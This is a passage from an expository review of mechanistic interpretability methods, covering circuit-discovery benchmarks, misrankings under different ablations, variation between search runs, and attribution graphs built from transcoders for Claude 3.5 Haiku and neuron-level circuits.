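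MIB, a 2025 benchmark, compares discovery methods on a fixed set of tasks. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that a version of EAP-IG has the best average on MIB, but it did badly in their own study of sequence copying. In models with more than 160 million parameters, EAP-IG's circuits recovered 2 to 15 per cent of the model's accuracy, compared with 79 to 99 per cent for ACDC's circuits of the same size. EAP-IG scores each connection separately, so the highest-scoring connections may not form a working path from input to output. A method's benchmark average is therefore a poor guide to how well it will do on a new task.

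Further checks can supplement faithfulness. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a program that prunes GPT-2 small, then checked whether ablating each circuit abolishes the behaviour, whether a random circuit of the same size fails, and whether the circuit contains the heads that earlier studies identified. On a simple logic puzzle, a circuit of 1,175 connections passed all three checks. After a little further training, the program found a circuit of 290 connections that was more faithful (0.92 against 0.83). Most of the first circuit was probably superfluous, but none of the checks had revealed this.

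### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

A search algorithm may come across a good circuit and discard it because another scores higher. Geng and colleagues measured how often this could happen, using ten InterpBench tasks and four tasks with published circuits in trained language models:

1. Collect many circuits of the same size for one task.
2. Score each by how closely its output probabilities match the model's, using one of three replacement values: activations from another prompt (resampling), averages or zeros.
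3. On 100 new prompts, record how often each circuit gives the same answer as the model. (For the later-year task, they counted any valid later year.) This step always uses resampling.
4. Count the pairs in which the circuit that does worse in step 3 got the higher score in step 2.

The first experiment used circuits made by swapping some of a known circuit's connections for others, without a search algorithm. On the later-year task, the worse circuit got the higher score in 4.4 per cent of pairs under resampling and 53.4 per cent under zero ablation. In those zero-ablation cases, the higher-scoring circuit gave a valid later year 25.5 percentage points less often, on average, than the other circuit. On one InterpBench task, circuits that outscored the built-in circuit under zero ablation agreed with the model 61 percentage points less often than the built-in circuit did.

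The second experiment used the output of four discovery methods. For the four language-model tasks, the table shows the share of pairs in which the worse circuit scored higher and, in brackets, the average loss in percentage points from choosing it. Edge-SP uses gradient descent to learn which connections to keep.

| Method | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
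| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

The resampling column is the fairest test, because both measurements then use the same intervention. Its losses are small. Each circuit ran three times on each of the 100 new prompts, so on a task with one answer per prompt, a loss of one point means 3 answers out of 300. Closeness of probabilities and agreement on the top answer can also rank circuits differently for harmless reasons. But in the first experiment, 333 of the 2,879 misrankings under resampling on the language-model tasks involved losses of at least five points, which are too large to dismiss. Changing the measure wouldn't remove the problem, since logit and probability differences also produced misrankings, often on the same pairs.

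Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. The parts inside a circuit normally receive signals from outside it, and ablation replaces those signals. A circuit may score well because it happens to tolerate the replacements. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the outside signals to their values in the intact model, trying up to 50 random selections for each pair. For 96 pairs, at least one selection corrected the ranking on both the original prompts and new ones. For 60 pairs, it was enough to restore about 5 per cent of the available groups of signals, typically the inputs to a single component.

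This is good evidence that the surroundings affect the ranking, but a restored signal may also carry part of the answer, as noted in the study. It would help to know how often the same procedure overturns a correct ranking. The comparison is also limited to which circuit better reproduces the model's answers under resampling, and a circuit could do that without being the mechanism the model uses.

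### Different circuits from different runs

If a search finds a mechanism, repeating the search should give roughly the same circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC three times for each model and type of word, on fresh samples of sequences, and the circuits differed even between runs with the same type of word. Rare words consistently produced larger circuits. But in the four larger models, the connections common to most word types were enough to recover at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance, which suggests that the circuits share a mechanism. A control supports this conclusion. The researchers trained small transformers to copy a word under one cue and answer from memory under another. In six networks that used different components for the two rules, the same tests detected the difference.

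A circuit's apparent accuracy depended heavily on how strictly it was tested. A strict test keeps only the connections that ACDC selected. A lenient one keeps all of a component's outgoing connections if ACDC selected at least one of them. The lenient test raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid differences between circuits. Many studies that report sets of heads use something like the lenient test, which can't check whether the arrows in their diagrams are correct.

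Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. This should remove connections that were included by chance, but it could also remove real constituents. If two heads do the same job and each search keeps one of them at random, neither may appear in most runs.

Wu and colleagues separate two sources of variation between circuits, one of which is the sample of prompts. They drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a larger dataset and compared the resulting circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that occur in either. Circuits found by conductance scoring overlapped with each other at least as much as those found by EAP-IG and were similarly faithful, so some of the variation between samples comes from the scoring method.

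Circuits also vary with the wording of the prompt, and better scoring doesn't remove this variation. When the researchers found a separate circuit for each prompt in GPT-2 small's subject-verb agreement task, the circuits fell into two groups by sentence template, and the groups shared almost no connections. The researchers infer that the model uses different circuits for different wordings, and that people may never find a comprehensive circuit for a task with countless possible wordings.

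Low overlap alone doesn't establish that the two groups are separate mechanisms, since the copying study shows that circuits with different connections can work equally well on each other's prompts. Wu and colleagues describe one failed transfer, in which a circuit that favoured plural verbs on one prompt made the model favour singular verbs when they patched it on another. Repeating that experiment systematically would show whether the two groups are two mechanisms or two selections from the same one.

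### Does membership depend on the method?

A circuit's faithfulness score depends on the intervention and the set of prompts used to test it. Miller and colleagues conclude that we can't say which circuit is best for a set of prompts until we also specify the ablation and the measure. This seems to make whether a component is part of a mechanism depend on the investigator's method. Few mechanists would accept this, since a kidney, for example, helps regulate the blood regardless of which instrument a surgeon uses to remove it.

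One reply draws on Craver and Kaplan's contrasts, although none of these studies uses their terms. Changing the intervention can change the question, just as changing the corrupted prompt can. In Miller and colleagues' example from the name task, zero ablation yields a circuit that includes whatever makes the model produce a name at all, while mean ablation leaves that in place and yields the parts that determine which name it produces. The first circuit helps answer "why a name rather than some other word?" and the second "why Mary rather than John?" Both answers are facts about the model. On this view, some of the misrankings under zero ablation aren't errors, because the score and the later check concerned different questions.

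The reply covers only choices that change the question, as the choice of replacement values and corrupted prompts does. Evaluating connections instead of whole heads changes the claim being tested, which is also legitimate if the researcher says so. But the order in which ACDC tests connections, its threshold and the random sample of prompts don't correspond to any contrast. The misrankings under resampling can't be justified by a difference in contrast either, because the intervention was the same both times. Zero ablation is also an awkward case, because few people want to know why a model answers "Rome" rather than whatever it would do with its activations set to zero.

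If two searches use the same kinds of prompt, replacement values and units but only one includes a particular head in its circuit, the contrast can't explain the difference. The two circuits may contain interchangeable parts, or one search may have wrongly included or omitted the head. Patching the head in the intact model, first alone and then together with the parts that replace it in the other circuit, can help distinguish these possibilities.

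## Attribution graphs and parts that belong to a substitute model

The circuits described so far consist of a network's own heads, neurons and connections, or of directions in their activity. In *Circuit Tracing*, published in March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic train a second network to imitate the feed-forward layers of the first, and trace circuits through the imitation instead. They do this because neurons with several unrelated functions make a circuit diagram hard to read.

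The substitute model's parts are easier to interpret, but they may not be parts of the original. A belt-driven bicycle can match the speed of a chain-driven one at every rate of pedalling, but a diagram showing a belt would be wrong about the chain-driven bicycle.

### From a model to a graph

Ameisen and colleagues call the substitute a cross-layer transcoder and its units features. A feature reads the residual stream at one layer by comparing it with a fixed direction. If x is the stream, e the direction and θ a threshold, the feature's activation is

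a = e·x if e·x is above θ, otherwise 0

The feature then adds a fixed vector, multiplied by a, to the output of the feed-forward layer at that depth, and does the same with other fixed vectors for the later layers. Building a graph takes six steps:

1. Train the features to reproduce the outputs of the real feed-forward layers, with a penalty for having many features active at once. The largest substitute for Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token.
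2. Label features by looking at the texts that activate them.
3. Run one prompt through the original model, record where each attention head attends, and hold these attention patterns fixed. Do the same with the rescaling factors.
4. Wherever the substitute's output differs from the real layer's, add the difference as a constant, called an error term.
5. Draw the graph. Each feature's input is now a simple sum of contributions from tokens, earlier features and error terms. An arrow's weight is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a fixed number, so a feature with an activation of 2 and a connection of 1.5 contributes 3.
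6. Prune the graph by removing whatever has little influence on the output. The default settings remove about nine tenths of the nodes and about 20 per cent of the explained behaviour. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

The result is an attribution graph, which describes how the model produced one token on one prompt.

### Adding 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Haiku. On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph contains two main routes to the answer. On the first, features for the approximate sizes of the two numbers activate a feature for "the sum is near 92". On the second, features for the final digits activate a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which activates another for "the sum ends in 5". The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

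Ameisen and colleagues call the feature that combines the two digits a lookup-table feature, and they give a reason to expect such a step in the original model too. A unit that applies a threshold to the sum of its inputs can't detect "the sum is 5" directly from the digits. If 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both activate it, then 1 + 3 or 2 + 4 must activate it as well, because the last two pairs together supply the same total input as the first two. The network therefore needs an intermediate step between the digits and their sum.

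When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got its answer, it described the school method of carrying a 1 to the tens column. The graph for the answer in that conversation contained the same kinds of features as before.

They then tested the graph by changing what Haiku's own feed-forward layers wrote, with the attention patterns held fixed. They set each group of features to the negative of its normal value:

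- Suppressing "ends in 6" changed the answer to 98 and left the rough-size route mostly intact.
- Suppressing "ends in 9" changed it to 91.
- Suppressing the rough-size features weakened that route and left the final-digit route alone.

Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits of the answers. The answer of 98 looks as if the model had added 9 to 9, but by the same reasoning the second answer should have been 92.

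A more convincing test used a list of references, where the same lookup feature is active when Haiku has to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998.

### How much of the model does a graph capture?

The addition case is one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in the successful cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

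The substitute is also a rough copy. Without error terms or fixed attention patterns, the best substitute for a small 18-layer research model matched that model's most likely next token on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model answered correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. Haiku's substitute had a larger reconstruction error than the 18-layer model's (21.7 per cent, compared with 11.5 per cent).

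Adding the error terms makes the substitute model match the original perfectly, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that it does so only on the input for which researchers computed them. The match is not evidence for the graph, because the error terms are whatever the features fail to reproduce.

Ameisen and colleagues measure how much a graph depends on error terms in two ways. Suppose a late feature receives 5 units of input: 3 from feature A, 1.5 from feature B and 0.5 from an error term. Features then supply 90 per cent of its input. But if A gets half of its own input from another error term, and B gets all of its input from the prompt, only 30 + 30 = 60 per cent of the late feature's input traces back to the prompt. Their completeness score averages figures like the 90 per cent over the graph, giving more weight to influential nodes. Their replacement score, like the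 60 per cent, counts only what traces back to the prompt, but it measures influence on the output. One example graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Higher is better for both, unlike for the normalised completeness score described earlier.

By Craver's norm, an error term is a larger gap than a filler term. Hodgkin and Huxley's "channel" at least specified what the missing parts did, whereas an error term has no interpretation and no incoming arrows. One prompt used odd spelling to disguise a request for malicious software. Nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace why Haiku refused.

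The simplified diagrams that accompany such studies leave out even more, and Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't score them. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the circuits Marks and colleagues interpreted in earlier work with learned features had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

A graph for a single prompt also lacks a contrast case. The addition graph includes features that are active because the prompt is about mathematics, but these don't help explain why the model answered 95 rather than 98. Single-prompt graphs omit inactive features, although their inactivity may be what needs explaining. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress. The researchers found them by comparing a prompt about the basketball player Michael Jordan with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. Ameisen and colleagues expect such paired prompts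 to be important in future work.

### What changing a feature tests

The experiments on Haiku were interventions in the original model, but they only partly settle whether the features are real. A feature implies that the original model's layers respond to a certain pattern, and that they then write a certain vector. A hypothetical example shows how the second claim can be true when the first is false.

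A layer contains a neuron that responds to the word "Colosseum" and adds 3 to the logit difference in favour of "Rome". In all the texts used to train the substitute, the Colosseum appears together with gladiators. The substitute could then learn a late feature that responds to gladiators and adds the same 3. It would reproduce the layer perfectly on those texts. On a prompt that mentions both, the graph would run from an early gladiator feature to the late one and on to "Rome". A researcher now tests the graph in the original model:

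| Intervention | Prediction from the graph | Result in the original |
|---|---|---|
| Remove what the late feature writes | "Rome" loses 3 points | It loses 3 points |
| Remove what the early feature writes | The late feature falls to 0 | It falls to 0 |
| Remove what the early feature writes | "Rome" loses 3 points | No change |

The first prediction succeeds because the layer does write that vector. The second succeeds because the late feature's activation is only a measurement of the stream, which the experimenter has just altered. The third fails because the real neuron still responds to "Colosseum".

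Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They say direct links between features are "nearly forced to be confirmed" when attention is fixed, and that the informative question is whether an effect reaches later features and the output. The addition experiments give stronger evidence than the first two rows of the table, since suppressing a digit feature changed the answer several steps later. But the effect could have reached the answer by a route that isn't in the graph.

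The size of the interventions is another weakness. A feature's activation is never negative in normal use, so setting it to a negative value violates the matching condition. The researchers found that setting features to zero often wasn't enough to change the output, and in one experiment on antonyms they had to insert features at six times their normal strength. They suspect their interventions capture the mechanism only partly.

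Broader tests gave mixed results. When the researchers ablated features on 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. The comparison included direct links, which guaranteed some of that agreement. The researchers also perturbed the original model and the version with error terms in the same way. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so short links in a graph are more trustworthy than long ones.

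### Is a feature a part of the original?

The original model contains no transcoder, so a feature can't be one of its parts the way an attention head is. A feature may still correspond to a part, if a single neuron reads and writes the same things. Or it may describe a pattern in the activity of many neurons, as "the gas is hotter" describes the molecules in a balloon, and such a description can belong in a true explanation. The gladiator feature neither corresponds to a part nor describes such a pattern, because it gives the wrong cause for what the layer writes.

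Cross-layer features raise a further difficulty. One feature can write to ten layers based on what it read at the first, whereas each layer of the original model computes its output from its own input. In one example, a graph built from separate transcoders for each layer had a chain of seven steps, all features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer version collapsed the chain into features at the first layer. If the original model has the chain, the shorter graph is easier to read but misrepresents how the model's parts are organised.

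The philosophers' accounts have different consequences here, though none of them discusses substitute models:

- **Mutual manipulability (2007)** admits only parts of the system. If only components count as parts, the candidates are the neurons behind a feature, and each needs its own tests. If directions in activity count too, the pattern itself can qualify.
- **Matched interlevel experiments (2021)** drop that restriction and ask whether an activity lies between input and output. What the layer writes in the gladiator case does lie between them, and it would pass all the experiments on prompts that mention both words. They don't reveal that the label is wrong about what triggers it.
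- **No De-Coupling** catches the error. In a text without gladiators, changing "Colosseum" to "Louvre" changes the answer and leaves the gladiator feature at zero, so the feature alone isn't coupled to the answer. Real graphs face the same test, because a set of features fails if some prompt changes the answer through the error terms alone. Adding the error terms repairs the coupling, but the set then amounts to the layer's whole output under another description.
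- **Couch's account** requires a part that the mechanism needed on the occasion. The substitute needs the gladiator feature, while the original needs only the Colosseum neuron.

### Features that match single neurons

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) measured how often features correspond to neurons in 13 publicly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They call a feature a neuron feature if its read and write directions both closely match those of the same neuron. In the late layers of Google's Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up 58 to 83 per cent of all feature activations, with the highest share in the largest model. They were much rarer in early layers.

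The remaining features had a weaker connection to the original. The researchers compared how the transcoder's output and the real layer's output change when the input changes slightly, which directly tests what the layer responds to. The match came almost entirely from neuron features, and the gladiator feature would fail this test.

Neuron features were also far more likely to reappear when the researchers trained a transcoder again from a different random start. In a set of 32,000 features, about 7,600 of the 8,100 neuron features had a close match in the second run, compared with about 2,200 of the other 24,000. But in the largest set, of a million features, about half of those that recurred weren't neuron features, so Shabalin and Piotrowski's conclusion that only neuron features recur is too strong.

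The other features may still be meaningful. For 76 per cent of 1,500 common two-word phrases, the researchers found a transcoder feature that was active on the phrase, while individual neurons detected almost none of the phrases. Such features may describe real patterns spread over many neurons, but a researcher who puts one in a circuit needs more evidence than its label. The study also didn't examine the substitute model that Anthropic trained for Haiku.

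### Circuits made of neurons

A circuit built from the model's own neurons needs no error terms and avoids the question of whether its components are parts of the model. Arora and colleagues found neuron circuits for subject-verb agreement that had close to ideal faithfulness and completeness scores. They argue that earlier comparisons underrated neurons by using the numbers in a feed-forward layer's output, each of which mixes contributions from many neurons. Circuits made of the neurons themselves were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of those numbers, and as sparse as circuits made of learned features.

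Arora and colleagues still used a simplified model with fixed attention patterns to rank the neurons, but they tested the resulting circuits in the original model. They also tested connections, starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, and needed about 100,000 of them to exceed 80 per cent faithfulness, far more than anyone could interpret one by one.

Arora and colleagues then used Llama 3.1 8B to repeat a case from Lindsey and colleagues, who had traced how Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Replacing Haiku's features for Texas with those for California had changed the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". In Llama, Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with high scores and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups as Haiku's features, including "Texas" and "say a capital".

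Strengthening or suppressing a group changed the model's top answer in the expected way for five of the six groups, the exception being "state". For most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

This suggests that the steps in Haiku's graph are more than products of the transcoder. The evidence is limited because the two studies used different models and the researchers picked the 23 neurons by hand, knowing which groups the earlier study had found. Using neurons also doesn't settle what each one does. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a neuron's strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as a feature's, but its weaker ones are much more mixed.

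### Where the heads attend

Neither kind of graph explains why attention heads attend where they do. On the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph for Haiku shows that the model answers "Sally" because a head copies "Sally" from earlier in the text, but not why the head attends to that word.

This gap would have hidden most of the name circuit in GPT-2 small. The S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name mover heads attend, so with attention held fixed, the graph would show "Mary" being copied to the output but not how the model selected "Mary" over "John". Interventions that keep the attention patterns fixed can't reveal the omission either.

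Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to fill this gap. A head scores each earlier position by multiplying the stream at its own position, q, by the stream at the earlier one, k, with a fixed matrix W in between. If each stream is a sum of features, the score splits into one term for every pair:

(q₁ + q₂)ᵀW(k₁ + k₂) = q₁ᵀWk₁ + q₁ᵀWk₂ + q₂ᵀWk₁ + q₂ᵀWk₂

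In the Aunt Sally case, much of the score came from features for "name of an aunt or uncle" on the word "Sally". When the researchers removed these features only from the score calculation, in a selected 3 to 10 per cent of heads, Haiku continued with generic aunts' names. When they also froze the attention of all the other heads, they could get the same effect by intervening on fewer than half as many heads. This suggests that other heads had been compensating, as the backup name movers do.

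The researchers also used the method to find that one of their guesses was wrong. They expected Haiku to evaluate "The color of a banana is yellow" by working out the banana's colour and then comparing it with "yellow". Instead, they found heads that respond directly when the object and colour match, and others that respond when they don't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads' scores changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

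The extension has limitations. It uses features that describe the residual stream instead of features that replace the feed-forward layers, so the steps through those layers are no longer simple sums. Error terms still hide some steps, such as how Haiku determines which option is correct in a multiple-choice question. A head's attention to one position also depends on its scores for the other positions, and the method doesn't automatically identify what made those scores lower.

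Later work approaches attention in two other ways. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) divides the space in which a head compares positions into interpretable parts, and measures how much of an attention score those parts leave unexplained. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) retrains the model so that its heads attend to fewer positions. In ten graphs for the retrained GPT-2, 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads were enough to explain 90 per cent of the influence between features. But those graphs describe the retrained model, which may not share all the original's mechanisms.
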